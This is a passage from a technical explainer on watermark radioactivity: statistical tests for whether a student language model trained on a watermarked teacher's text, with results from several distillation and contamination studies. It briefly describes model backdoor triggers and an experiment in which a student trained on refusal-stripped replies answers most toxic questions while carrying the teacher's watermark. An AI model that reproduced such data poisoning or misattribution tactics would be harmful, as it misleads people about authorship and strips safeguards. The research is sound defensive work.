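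These rules make it possible to calculate the p-value. If a student never trained on watermarked text, whatever token it predicts after a window it is seeing for the first time is green with probability $\gamma$. The preceding text depends on the key, because the teacher used the key to write it, but that text reflects the green lists of other windows. With a good hash function, those lists carry no information about the green list for this window. The first rule keeps the tester from counting the same outcome twice, so the number of green tokens follows the same binomial distribution as in ordinary detection.

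This argument relies on the teacher choosing each token without looking ahead. If the teacher wrote several complete drafts and kept the one with the most green tokens, a window would be more likely to appear in the final text when its natural continuation was green. A clean student that predicted the natural continuation would then score above chance.

### Checking the test on a clean student

If the test is valid, a student that never trained on watermarked text should get p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. Sander and colleagues checked this with a student fine-tuned on unwatermarked replies, scoring a million tokens in each test. The right-hand column shows the results when they scored each combination of window and token only once but didn't exclude copying.

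| Access | Average p-value with both rules | Average p-value without the copying rule |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.46 | 0.053 |
| Closed | 0.42 | below $10^{-30}$ |

The values in the right-hand column are false alarms. Without the copying rule, a tester with closed access would have wrongly accused a developer with what looked like near certainty.

The averages are slightly below 0.5 with both rules. The average of ten evenly spread p-values typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.09, so this could be chance. Sander and colleagues suspect a small remaining bias, possibly because phrases shorter than the window still create some dependence between tokens.

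To save computation, the researchers ran this check on a single clean student, varying the keys, watermark settings and texts. Fernandez acknowledges that this is not enough on its own to establish validity. A handful of tests also can't show that p-values of $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-30}$ are accurate, since that would require a huge number of clean runs, so confidence in them depends on the mathematical argument.

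A small error in $\gamma$, the assumed fraction of green tokens, can distort a test on very long sequences even if it would go unnoticed in an ordinary text. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025), which applies a green-list watermark to models that generate images as sequences of tokens, used $\gamma=0.25$ in its test, but the green list contained 242 of 971 tokens, or 24.92%. On sequences of more than a million tokens, this difference raised the p-values of unwatermarked images. The error made the test too cautious, but a green list slightly larger than a quarter of the tokens would have caused false alarms.

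Sander and colleagues found false alarms of this kind in an earlier watermark that replaces words with synonyms. Its test assumes that each synonym has a fixed frequency in natural text. On unwatermarked instructions and answers, the test gave a p-value of 0.76 for 10 lines, 0.16 for 100, $2\times10^{-7}$ for 500 and $9\times10^{-13}$ for 1,000. The assumed frequency was slightly wrong, and this error became more statistically significant with more data. A keyed green list avoids this problem because its green words are chosen at random.

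To find out how a clean student would score, *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) instead compares the suspect with models that did not train on the watermarked data. This requires fewer assumptions, but with 99 clean models the smallest p-value the tester can claim directly is 0.01.

Huang and colleagues get an exact p-value from the randomness of the key. Their key is a random set of 250 word pairs, and they edit a dataset so that the words in each pair appear together more often. They then count how many of the secret pairs co-occur unusually often in a student's outputs, and calculate the probability that another random set of 250 pairs would match or exceed that count. If the student was not trained on the edited dataset, the secret set is like any other random set, so the p-value is valid even if the student's outputs are very repetitive.

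### How small an effect the test can find

If $s$ of the $N$ scored tokens are green, the p-value under the binomial distribution is

$$P(S > s) = I_\gamma(s+1,\,N-s)$$

where $S$ is the number of green tokens that a clean student would produce and $I_\gamma$ is the regularized incomplete beta function, a standard way to add up the tail of a binomial distribution. The appendix of Sander and colleagues writes "$\ge$" on the left-hand side, but the expression on the right leaves out the case where $S$ equals $s$ exactly. In the example below, including it would raise the p-value by only about 2%.

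In their open-access tests, $N$ is 225,000 and $\gamma$ is 0.25. A clean student should produce about 56,250 green predictions, with a standard deviation of about 205. A p-value of $10^{-5}$ corresponds to a $Z$ of about 4.26, or roughly 876 extra green predictions. The test can therefore detect an increase from 25% green predictions to 25.39%.

In the best case worked out earlier, a completely flat distribution, 87% of the teacher's watermarked tokens are green, which is 62 points above chance. If 5% of the student's training text is watermarked, a student that perfectly learned the mixture at some window would have an excess of 5% of 62 points, or about 3.1 points. The required excess of 0.39 points is about one eighth of that, so the test reaches $10^{-5}$ if one in eight of the scored windows carries the fully learned bias and the rest carry none.

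The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of text.

| Tokens scored | Excess needed for $p \approx 10^{-5}$ | Share of windows that must carry the full 3.1-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10.7 points | impossible |
| 10,000 | 1.85 points | 60% |
| 225,000 | 0.39 points | 13% |
| 600,000 | 0.24 points | 8% |

A single reply could never be enough for this test, however well the student model had learned the watermark. The share of watermarked text in the training data matters just as much. If that share drops from 5% to 1%, the largest possible excess falls to 0.62 points, and almost two thirds of the windows in a 225,000-token test would have to carry that excess.

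Real text is more predictable than text drawn from a flat distribution, and real student models learn the watermark's bias only partly, so the tester needs a larger share of windows than the table gives.

On the other hand, the 3.1 points apply to tokens sampled from the student, while reading mode scores only the most likely token, which can magnify a small bias. Suppose that, without a watermark, a student would choose "big" 52% of the time and "large" 48%, and that only "large" is green. With 5% watermarked text, a perfect learner raises "large" to 50.3%. In sampled text, the share of "large" would rise by just over two points, but the top prediction would switch from "big" to "large" every time. If the split had started at 60/40, the same training would leave the top prediction unchanged. The calculation is therefore a rough guide to the size of effect that matters, and only experiments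 can show how much students learn.

### Other ways to find out what a model trained on

Testers can look for evidence of training without an inherited watermark. The methods differ mainly in what the tester has to hold.

| Method | What the tester must hold | Preparation before training | Access to the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark radioactivity | The key, and watermarked text like the student's training data | The teacher watermarks its output | Open or closed |
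| Membership inference | The actual training text, and similar text the student did not use | None | Open |
| Planted facts | The invented facts and plausible alternatives | Someone puts the facts into the training text | Open or closed |
| Backdoor | A secret trigger and the response it should produce | Someone puts examples of both into the training text | Closed is enough |

*Membership inference* relies on the tendency that a model usually predicts text better if it has trained on it. Sander and colleagues cut the teacher's saved replies into pieces of 256 tokens and measured the student's average prediction penalty on each piece. They adjusted for how well the piece compresses, since repetitive text is easier to predict. They then compared the results with those for new text from the same teacher, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative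 distributions.

Testing whether the student has memorised the teacher's replies can give p-values as low as $10^{-30}$ without any watermark, when the tester has open access and knows exactly which replies the student used. A company that has kept its logs and can download the suspect model may therefore not need a watermark. But this method stopped working when the student had used less than about 2% of the saved replies, because the rest looked just like new text. In the same setting, with 5% of the student's training data watermarked, the watermark test still gave p-values below $10^{-5}$ when the student had used only 0.1% of the saved text. The watermark test looks for a preference that runs through all the teacher's output, so it doesn't depend on the student having memorised particular passages.

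Someone who controls part of the training text can instead plant information in it that a model could not learn anywhere else. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, invented an Argentine dish called Heritage Pie, made with pheasant, okra and papaya. They wrote 1,000 documents about it, mixed them with 100 million tokens of ordinary text and trained the existing model OLMo-7B on the result.

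With open access, they compared the model's prediction penalty for the invented facts with its penalty for 1,000 control versions, such as a Heritage Pie from France that contains turkey. The penalty for the planted version was 5.4 standard deviations below the average control, and still 4.6 below after further training on trivia questions. With closed access, they asked the model about the pie, and its answers gave the planted details 76.5% of the time.

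This test is easy to explain to a court or a journalist, and the tester doesn't need a copy of the whole training set. The drawback is that the training text has to contain false statements. Cui and colleagues propose hiding them in web pages so that scrapers collect them but ordinary visitors don't see them. A chatbot developer can't hide them this way, because the customer reads the same reply that a student model might later train on.

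A model with a backdoor answers a secret trigger, such as an odd phrase, with a response that no ordinary model would give. The tester sends the trigger and checks the reply. As with planted facts, the evidence comes from particular examples, so a developer can remove it by finding and deleting them. A watermark instead spreads its bias across the teacher's ordinary replies, none of which has to contain anything false or strange.

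## How strongly students inherit watermarks

A student can inherit a watermark even when only a small share of its training text is watermarked, but the inherited bias is slight. In Sander and colleagues' experiments, a student trained entirely on watermarked text favoured green tokens in about 30% of its predictions, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

### The main experiment

Sander and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1 7B on six versions of a dataset of 100,000 instruction/answer pairs generated by Llama-2-chat 7B, each with about 14 million tokens. The share of pairs with a green-list watermark was 0, 1, 5, 10, 50 or 100%. They chose a student from the previous Llama generation because sharing a base model with the teacher might have biased the results.

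| | Known data | Unknown data |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | $p$ below $10^{-30}$ with 1% watermarked | $p$ below $10^{-5}$ with 5% watermarked, about $10^{-15}$ with 10% |
| Closed access | $p$ below $10^{-10}$ with 1% watermarked | $p$ about $10^{-5}$ with 10% watermarked |

If the tester has the student's actual training text, having 1% of it watermarked is more than enough to detect the watermark with a p-value of $10^{-5}$. Without that text, the watermarked share must be about 5% if the tester has open access to the student and about 10% if access is closed.

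Detection also improves when the tester knows part of the training text. With open access and 5% of the training text watermarked, the p-value was about $10^{-6.5}$ when the student had used 1% of the tester's saved replies, $10^{-16}$ when it had used 5%, and below $10^{-30}$ when it had used 10%.

These figures are averages of $\log_{10} p$ over ten runs, which can make a test look more dependable than it is. Two runs with p-values of $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-8}$ average to $10^{-5}$, although the weaker run would convince few people. In the closed-access test with unknown data and 10% watermarked text, the worst of the ten runs gave a p-value of 0.004. The runs used different test texts on the same student, because training many students would have taken too much compute. They therefore don't show how much inheritance varies between training runs.

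The threshold depends on the watermark and on how the developer fine-tunes the student, so Sander and colleagues do not claim that 5% is enough in general. They are more confident in the comparisons, such as the advantage of open over closed access.

The watermark had little effect on the student's abilities. The student's average score on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding was 15.8 after training on unwatermarked text and 15.7 after training on fully watermarked text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 28.4% before fine-tuning, 33.6% after training on unwatermarked text and 31.0% after training on fully watermarked text. These scores alone would give a developer no reason to suspect a watermark.

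### How large the learned bias is

You can separate the size of the bias from the number of tokens scored by solving the binomial formula for the share of green predictions that would produce the reported p-value.

For the student whose training text was 10% watermarked, a p-value of $10^{-15}$ from 225,000 predictions implies that about 25.7% of them were green, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

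Sander and colleagues also trained students entirely on watermarked text and changed one training setting at a time. They scored 10,000 predictions for each student, with open access and unknown data. The last column of the table is approximate because it is calculated from their p-values.

| Training set-up | Average $\log_{10} p$ | Implied share of green predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Main set-up | −32.4 | 30.3% |
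| Learning rate five times higher | −49.6 | 31.6% |
| Learning rate ten times higher | −58.0 | 32.2% |
| One pass over the data instead of three | −20.8 | 29.2% |
| Four passes | −34.8 | 30.5% |
| Low-rank adapters | −11.0 | 27.9% |
| Student with 13 billion parameters | −33.2 | 30.3% |

The p-values differ by a factor of $10^{47}$, but the implied shares all lie between 28% and 32%. Most of the inheritance happens in the first pass over the data, and each later pass adds less. A higher learning rate makes each update larger, so the student fits the training text more closely and picks up more of the bias.

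Fine-tuning the student with low-rank adapters weakened the inherited watermark the most, reducing the student's excess from 5.3 points to 2.9. This method trains a small set of added weights while the original weights stay fixed. Many developers use it to save memory, so they may weaken an inherited watermark without intending to.

The teacher's text had a much stronger bias. Its passages of 50 to 150 tokens had an average p-value of $10^{-7.2}$, which corresponds to roughly half the tokens being green, or an excess of about 25 points. Even when trained only on this text, the student showed only about a fifth of that excess in its predictions. This isn't surprising, since the test includes many windows that the student rarely or never saw in training.

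Using a larger teacher made almost no difference to how strongly students inherited the watermark. The average $\log_{10} p$ was −31.1 and −31.7 with the two larger Llama-2-chat models, compared with −32.4 for the 7B teacher.

The choice of text to mix with the watermarked text matters more. In the main experiment, the unwatermarked part also came from the teacher. When Sander and colleagues replaced it with instructions and answers written by people, keeping 10% of the data watermarked, the average $\log_{10} p$ fell from −15 to −32. They suggest that human writing shares fewer phrases with the watermarked text. The teacher's unwatermarked replies contain many of the same windows without the bias, so they partly cancel the bias the student learns for those windows. The 5% result may therefore come from a fairly difficult case for the tester, though this is a single comparison.

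### Window length, language and longer messages

To compare watermarks, Sander and colleagues had Llama-2 7B write watermarked continuations of the openings of English Wikipedia articles. They trained Llama-1 7B on these continuations, then scored 30,000 tokens of the student's own text.

| Window length | Green list, $\log_{10} p$ | Aaronson and Kirchner, $\log_{10} p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | −43.7 | −47.2 |
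| 2 tokens | −10.2 | −18.4 |
| 4 tokens | −1.4 | −2.8 |

All six watermarks were about equally easy to detect in the training text. Those with longer windows were harder for the student to learn, because longer windows recur less often, both in its training text and in the text that the tester scores.

With a four-token window, the green-list watermark gives a p-value of only about 0.04, even though all the training text was watermarked. But the test was fairly small. With the 600,000 tokens of the main closed-access test, $Z$ would be about 4.5 times larger if the bias stayed the same, and the p-value would be far below $10^{-5}$. A four-token window makes inheritance hard to detect but doesn't rule it out. Google's SynthID-Text uses a window of this length, so its watermark may be similarly hard to find in a student.

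Aaronson and Kirchner's scheme left at least as strong a trace as the green list at every window length, even though it is distortion-free.

The trace is weaker when the tester checks text in a different language from the watermarked training data. After training a student on watermarked English, Sander and colleagues scored 250,000 tokens of its text in each of several languages. The lowest p-value was below $10^{-50}$, and the others ranged from $10^{-7.8}$ to $10^{-2.1}$. Text in another language shares few windows with the English training data. The windows it does share could come from names, numbers and punctuation, although the experiment did not test this.

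A watermark can also carry a message, such as a customer number. Sander and colleagues tried a version in which the key divides the vocabulary into four groups at each position instead of two, and the program favours the group that stands for the next piece of the message. They then read the message back from text written by the student. Accuracy increased with the share of watermarked training text and was lower for 32-bit messages than for 8-bit ones. In principle, a company could use such a message to find out which customer's replies a student was trained on.

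### Training a student to write with a watermark

The tests so far check for a faint bias across thousands of tokens. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) had the harder goal of training a student whose ordinary replies would trigger an ordinary watermark detector. They wanted this for models with downloadable weights, because anyone who runs such a model can switch off a watermark that a sampling program adds, but can't as easily remove one that the model has learned to produce.

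They used Llama 2 7B as both teacher and student and tried two kinds of training:

- **From logits.** The student read ordinary web text and learned to match the probabilities that the teacher would have after the watermark was applied.
- **From text.** The teacher wrote 640,000 watermarked passages of 256 tokens each, and the student trained on them once.

Both involved about 164 million tokens, nearly twelve times as many as in Sander and colleagues' dataset. The researchers then ran the ordinary detector on 200-token passages. The table gives the median p-values, with $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\delta = 2$ for the green lists. A window of 0 means the same green list applies at every token position.

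| Watermark | Teacher, watermark added in sampling | Student trained on logits | Student trained on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, window 0 | $6\times10^{-16}$ | $2\times10^{-17}$ | $2\times10^{-15}$ |
| Green list, window 1 | $4\times10^{-18}$ | $7\times10^{-9}$ | $8\times10^{-7}$ |
| Green list, window 2 | $9\times10^{-18}$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Aaronson and Kirchner, window 2 | $10^{-75}$ | $2\times10^{-12}$ | $3\times10^{-17}$ |
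| Aaronson and Kirchner, window 3 | $5\times10^{-73}$ | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Aaronson and Kirchner, window 4 | $4\times10^{-72}$ | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A fixed green list transfers almost perfectly, because the student only has to learn that some words are more common than usual. Watermarks with longer windows are harder to learn, as Sander and colleagues also found. Weaker watermarks are also harder to learn. With a window of one token, lowering $\delta$ from 2 to 1 raised the median p-value of the student trained on text to 0.02.

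Overall, training on text worked about as well as training on logits, so the teacher's replies alone are enough to pass on a strong watermark, as the cross-entropy argument predicts.

When the green list depends on the two preceding tokens, the program that Gu and colleagues used adds those tokens' numbers to get its seed. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so this allows only about 64,000 green lists, twice as many as with a one-token window. If the student had discovered the addition rule, the longer window should have been only slightly harder to learn. Instead, the median p-value rose from $8\times10^{-7}$ to 0.1, so the student probably learned preferences for individual pairs of tokens rather than the rule behind them.

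More data makes the watermark stronger. Gu and colleagues varied the amount from about 5 million to 164 million tokens for three of the easier watermarks, and p-values were still falling at the upper end. Even with the least data, they were below the 0.5 expected without a watermark. Training on logits for five times as long with the two-token green list lowered the median p-value from 0.1 to 0.012.

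Gu and colleagues also tested a scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which takes its random numbers from a long key based on each token's position rather than on the preceding tokens. Students learned it well if every passage started at the same point in the key. With 256 possible starting points, the student trained on logits had a median p-value of 0.08, while the one trained on text still reached $10^{-4}$, the lowest value this detector could produce. Gu and colleagues suggest that complete passages help because each one keeps the same starting point throughout, whereas ordinary web text contains no clue about where the key starts.

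A different tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) doesn't prevent inheritance either. After training on the Llama 2 passages, Pythia 1.4B, a smaller student with its own tokenizer, had median p-values of $2\times10^{-17}$, $4\times10^{-6}$ and 0.1 for green lists with windows of 0, 1 and 2 tokens. These are close to the larger student's results.

Using one key for half of the passages and another for the rest weakened the learning considerably. The student trained on one-token green lists learned both watermarks, but only weakly, with median p-values of 0.01 and 0.03 for the two keys, compared with $8\times10^{-7}$ for a single key.

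The students also picked up the repetition that Aaronson and Kirchner's watermark causes when its window is short. About 34% of the three-token sequences in the teacher's passages were repeats, and the student trained on these passages had the same rate. The student trained on logits, using human text as input, had a rate of 11%. Some of the very small p-values for this watermark may reflect the repetition, because the detector also counted the tokens in repeated phrases.

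Gu and colleagues showed that a watermark can mislead people about which model wrote a text. They had Llama-2-chat 7B write 52,000 watermarked replies, removed the refusals, and trained Alpaca 7B on the rest. On a set of 200 toxic questions, the chat model gave no harmful answers, while the student gave harmful answers to 71%, compared with 80% for Alpaca before this training. The harmful answers had a median watermark p-value of 0.002. Because the student inherited the chat model's watermark but not its tendency to refuse, the chat model's owner could be blamed for text that its model would have refused to write.

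*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) later repeated the training on logits with a newer student, Qwen3-4B. A detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts caught 76% of the student's 200-token passages. A green-list watermark added during sampling, with about the same effect on text quality, was caught 96% of the time.

### Inheritance in models trained from scratch

All these students were already trained models before they were fine-tuned. In *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, any one source is a tiny share of that text. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) tested whether a watermark would still leave a trace at this stage.

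Developers compare models on public benchmarks, but the questions often end up in training data, which inflates the scores. To detect this, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rephrase the questions of three benchmarks with a green-list watermark, using a separate key for each benchmark. They set $\gamma$ to 0.5 and $\delta$ to as much as 4. Existing models scored about the same on the rephrased questions as on the originals, with some discrepancies on MMLU.

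They then trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, in 10,000 steps. In some runs, they used the watermarked questions and answers for 4, 8 or 16 of those steps instead. The test used the known questions and open access. Each cell gives the p-value, then the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

| Steps on the benchmarks | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
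|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | $10^{-3}$, +4.3 | 0.06, +3.1 | $10^{-5.7}$, +5.1 |
| 8 | $10^{-5.5}$, +9.5 | $10^{-4.5}$, +9.9 | below $10^{-12}$, +10.2 |
| 16 | below $10^{-12}$, +18.2 | below $10^{-12}$, +24.9 | below $10^{-12}$, +23.5 |

The test clearly detected four steps on MMLU, although they are only 0.04% of the training. This share is much smaller than in the fine-tuning experiments, but the results are not directly comparable, because the student saw exactly the same questions several times and the tester had those questions. ARC-Challenge gave the weakest result after four steps. It had less text to score, with only 64,000 tokens compared with 325,000 for the MMLU questions.

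Smaller models needed more exposure to gain about six points on MMLU. Models with 1 billion, 360 million and 135 million parameters took 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, and the p-value was around $10^{-5}$ in each case. The trace was therefore more closely related to how much a model had memorised than to how often it had seen the text.

Longer windows made the watermark easier to detect, the reverse of the earlier result. On ARC-Easy after 16 steps, the average $\log_{10} p$ was −6 for a window of 0, −26 for one token and −39 for two. In all three cases, 53% of predictions were green, against 50% by chance. The p-values differed because the rule against scoring repeats left the tester about 5,000, 28,000 and 47,000 tokens to count, respectively. A short window helps when the tester has unlimited text and needs the student to have learned many of its windows, but a longer window leaves more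 independent evidence when the tester has only one small, known text.

Reading mode requires the student's predictions to line up with the watermark's tokens, a weakness that Gu and colleagues' approach avoids. Sander and colleagues used the same tokenizer for the rephrasing model and the student. If the tokenizers differed, the tester could score only tokens that both vocabularies contain, which would weaken the test.

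*STAMP Your Content* (2025) reports that the same method, the radioactivity test, missed contamination that the paper's own method detected. The experiment used a weaker watermark ($\delta = 2$) and four repetitions of the test questions in the training data. The radioactivity test gave p-values of 0.61 and 0.13 on two benchmarks. Researchers may not tune a rival's method well, but the result is plausible because the strongest results from training on benchmarks came with $\delta = 4$ and more repetitions.

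### What happens when training continues

Developers often train a model further after fine-tuning it on a teacher's text, which could weaken the watermark. Sander and colleagues took the student trained on 10% watermarked text and fine-tuned it again on OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations. The average $\log_{10} p$ rose from −15 to −8.

If the number of scored tokens was the same, the second training removed less than a third of the bias, since $Z$ fell from about 7.9 to 5.6. The magnitude of $\log_{10} p$ fell by about half because it changes roughly with the square of the bias.

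Gu and colleagues got a seemingly very different result. They further trained students that had learned to write with a watermark, using about 41 million tokens of ordinary web text. The detector could then no longer find the watermark in 200-token passages, and Gu and colleagues concluded that the training had removed it.

Both results can be right. In a 200-token passage with $\gamma = 0.25$, the share of green tokens must be about seven points above chance for a p-value of 0.01. Sander and colleagues' open-access test needs an excess of only 0.39 points for a p-value of $10^{-5}$. A watermark can therefore be undetectable in individual replies but still detectable across hundreds of thousands of predictions. Gu and colleagues did not run a test of that size after the extra training, so it isn't known whether a trace remained in their students.

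Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that a trainer who deliberately tries to avoid inheriting a teacher's watermark can do so and still gain the teacher's abilities.

### Watermarks stored in the weights

Some watermarks are in the model's weights from the start, so the model needs no special sampling program. GaussMark, the scheme on which MarkTune builds, adds a small random number to each weight in a selected part of the model. These numbers, $\xi$, are the key. To test a text $y$, the detector calculates

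$$\psi(y) = \frac{\langle \xi,\ \nabla \log p_{\text{ref}}(y)\rangle}{\sigma\,\lVert\nabla \log p_{\text{ref}}(y)\rVert}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the original, unmarked model gives the text, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random numbers. The gradient, $\nabla \log p_{\text{ref}}(y)$, is the direction in which the selected weights would have to move to make the text more likely. If the text has nothing to do with the key, $\psi$ follows a standard normal distribution. If the marked model wrote the text, the gradient tends to point slightly toward the key, and $\psi$ is larger. The idea resembles the secret directions in Sablayrolles and colleagues' radioactive images.

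Larger random numbers make the watermark easier to detect but damage the model's writing. Zhao and colleagues therefore start with small ones and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for writing passages with a larger $\psi$. A second term in the training objective keeps the model good at predicting human text. With Llama 2 7B and the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, reinforcement learning raised the detection rate for 200-token passages from 71% to 98%, with almost no change in text quality.

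A student can inherit this watermark too. Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked copy of Llama 2 7B to match the marked model's probabilities on ordinary web text, and the detector flagged 92% of the student's passages. This scheme has no windows to memorise, which may explain why the student inherited so much of the watermark. However, the student and teacher started from the same original weights, and the student was trained on the teacher's full probabilities. The experiment doesn't show whether a student would inherit the watermark from text alone, or whether a smaller or unrelated model would inherit it at all.

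Further training weakens watermarks in the weights as well. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a strong GaussMark watermark, with a detection rate of 97%, and then trained all its weights on ordinary web text. The rate fell to 89% after 200 steps and 73% after 1,000. Their own MarkTune watermark remained clearly detectable after 1,500 steps with low-rank adapters, but they did not test it against training that updates every weight.

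## Marks designed to be learned by a student

An ordinary watermark is meant to help its owner recognise text. A student inherits it only as a side effect, because the green lists are random and take no account of how a student learns. In 2026, several research groups instead chose marks based on how training on them affects a student.

A mark designed to be learned may be harder to hide, because a student can learn only a pattern that recurs. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) reports this conflict in models that control robots by turning random noise into actions. Its main watermark used keyed noise with exactly the same distribution as ordinary noise, so the actions contained no recurring pattern. After a student had learned to imitate the actions, a test for the mark scored 0.504 and 0.508 on two models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second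 watermark chose a fixed bias for the noise based on the robot's current state, so the same state always produced the same bias. Students inherited this mark, and the test scored between 0.74 and 0.87.

In text, the same window of tokens already produces the same green list each time it appears. The remaining problem is how to make a student learn more from that list without ruining the teacher's answers.

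### Choosing tokens by their effect on training

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) keeps the green list but changes how strongly the teacher favours each token on it. Despite its name, the method is a keyed watermark rather than a natural fingerprint. It adapts antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues designed to make a teacher's replies harmful to train on.

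The owner doesn't know which student will train on the text, so a small model, the *proxy student*, stands in for it. At a given point in the text, the proxy gives each token $i$ a probability $q_i$. Its total probability for the green list $S$ is

$$L = \sum_{i \in S} q_i$$

The aim is to write tokens that would increase $L$ if the proxy trained on them. The derivation takes four steps.

1. A small training step on token $t$ moves the proxy's weights in the direction $\nabla \log q_t$, which makes $t$ more likely. The resulting change in $L$ is roughly proportional to
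$$\Delta_t = \langle \nabla \log q_t,\ \nabla L \rangle$$
This inner product is large and positive when making $t$ more likely also makes green tokens in general more likely. Calculating it directly would require a separate pass through the proxy for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a word.

2. The logits offer a shortcut. Raising the logit of token $i$ slightly changes $L$ at the rate
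$$r_i = q_i\,(\mathbf{1}[i \in S] - L)$$
where $\mathbf{1}[i \in S]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. The rate is positive for green tokens and negative for red ones. In both cases it is close to zero if the token is very unlikely.

3. Training on $t$ raises the logit of $t$ and lowers every logit in proportion to its probability. All the logits depend on the same weights, however, so a change to one spills over to others. A matrix $K$ describes the spillover, and the inner product becomes
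$$\Delta_t = (e_t - q)^{\top} K\, r$$
where $e_t$ is a list of zeros with a 1 at position $t$.

4. Xu and colleagues assume that there is no spillover and that every logit is equally easy to move, which makes $K$ a multiple of the identity matrix. They call this the *isotropic approximation*. It leaves $r_t$ minus a term that is the same for every token, and softmax ignores a constant added to all the logits. The result is
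$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbf{1}[t \in S] - L)$$

The program multiplies $\Delta_t$ by a strength $\lambda$ and adds it to the teacher's score for the token before sampling.

The approximation is exact if training changes only the proxy's final linear layer. That layer computes the logits as $z = Wh + b$, where $h$ is the proxy's internal summary of the text so far, and $K$ then equals $(\lVert h \rVert^2 + 1)$ times the identity matrix. Training a real student usually changes many layers, and a step that makes "large" more likely probably affects "big" as well. The formula therefore takes little compute to predict what a student will learn, but only experiments can show how accurate the prediction is.

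### An example with four tokens

In this example, the proxy and the teacher give the same probabilities to four possible words, and "large" and "purple" are green, so $L$ is 0.52. The last two columns show the teacher's probabilities after a uniform green-list boost with $\delta = 2$ and after Xu and colleagues' adjustment with $\lambda = 5$, both at a temperature of 1.

| Token | List | Original probability | $\Delta_t$ | Uniform boost | Antidistillation |
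|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "large" | green | 50% | +0.240 | 85.5% | 88.0% |
| "big" | red | 40% | −0.208 | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| "vast" | red | 8% | −0.042 | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| "purple" | green | 2% | +0.010 | 3.4% | 1.1% |

Both methods produce a green token about 89% of the time. The uniform boost does this partly by making "purple" more likely, while the antidistillation adjustment makes "purple" less likely.

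Writing "purple" would damage the text and teach the student very little. If the student starts with the original probabilities and a single training step changes its logits directly, with a step size of 1, training on "large" raises its probability of choosing a green word from 52% to 71%. Training on "purple" lowers that probability to 51%, even though "purple" is green, because "purple" starts out so unlikely that it gains less than "large" loses.

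When training is short, plausible green tokens are therefore more efficient to train on, and forced ones are mostly wasted. By the cross-entropy argument, though, a student trained for long enough on enough text would eventually match the teacher's tilt toward "purple" too.

The formula also protects words that the teacher has to get right. Suppose "Obama" is red and has a probability of 99.5% after "Barack", and a single green token has the remaining 0.5%. A uniform boost of 7, which Xu and colleagues used in some experiments, raises the wrong token to 85%. Their own method, at the setting they compared with this boost ($\lambda = 256$), raises it to only 6%. When a green and a red word are equally likely, the same $\lambda$ makes the green word practically certain.

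The protection depends on the proxy being as confident as the teacher. If a weaker proxy gives similar probabilities to two possible answers to a calculation, the adjustment can make the teacher write the wrong one. This may partly explain why strong settings still reduce accuracy a lot.

### A test with a guaranteed error rate

To test a student, Xu and colleagues collect $n$ points in the teacher's text, each with a different watermark window, and average the student's green probability over them. With closed access, they sample one token at each point and count the green ones. If $g$ is the average and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary that is green, the p-value is

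$$p = \exp\left(-2n(g-\gamma)^2\right)$$

With 10,000 points and an average 1.5 points above $\gamma$, the exponent is −4.5 and $p$ is about 0.011.

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 strays a given distance from its expected value. It is conservative because it has to hold however widely the numbers are spread. For 10,000 fair coin flips, the same excess gives a $Z$ of 3 and a p-value of 0.0013, about an eighth of what the formula gives. With open access the true p-value is typically smaller still, because a student's green probability at a given point is often well between 0 and 1, so it varies less than a coin flip.

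A conservative test produces fewer false positives but misses more students. Xu and colleagues ran the test on 100 students trained on unwatermarked replies, and the share with a p-value below any threshold never exceeded that threshold.

### What the marks cost the teacher

Xu and colleagues compared their method with the uniform boost on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), conversations (OASST1) and short programming tasks (MBPP). For the first two, the teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B. The programming experiments used similar models, but the teacher and proxy were specialised in code. The window was two tokens, and half the vocabulary was green.

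They mostly ran unknown-data tests, using new teacher answers to the questions the student had trained on. Many real cases would be harder for the tester, because the owner wouldn't know the questions either.

In all three domains, their method gave lower p-values than the uniform boost for the same quality of teacher output. At one level of accuracy on the mathematics problems, the p-value was 0.01 with their method and 0.09 with the uniform boost. By the formula above, the excess of green tokens was about 1.4 times as large with their method, which is a moderate improvement.

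The teacher's performance drops much more than it did in the earlier inheritance experiments, which used weaker boosts. The table gives the teacher's GSM8K accuracy at the settings that Xu and colleagues paired.

| $\lambda$, antidistillation | Teacher accuracy | $\delta$, uniform boost | Teacher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | about 80% | 5 | about 80% |
| 140 | 67% | 6 | 66% |
| 256 | 52% | 7 | 47% |
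| 384 | about 40% | 7.5 | about 40% |

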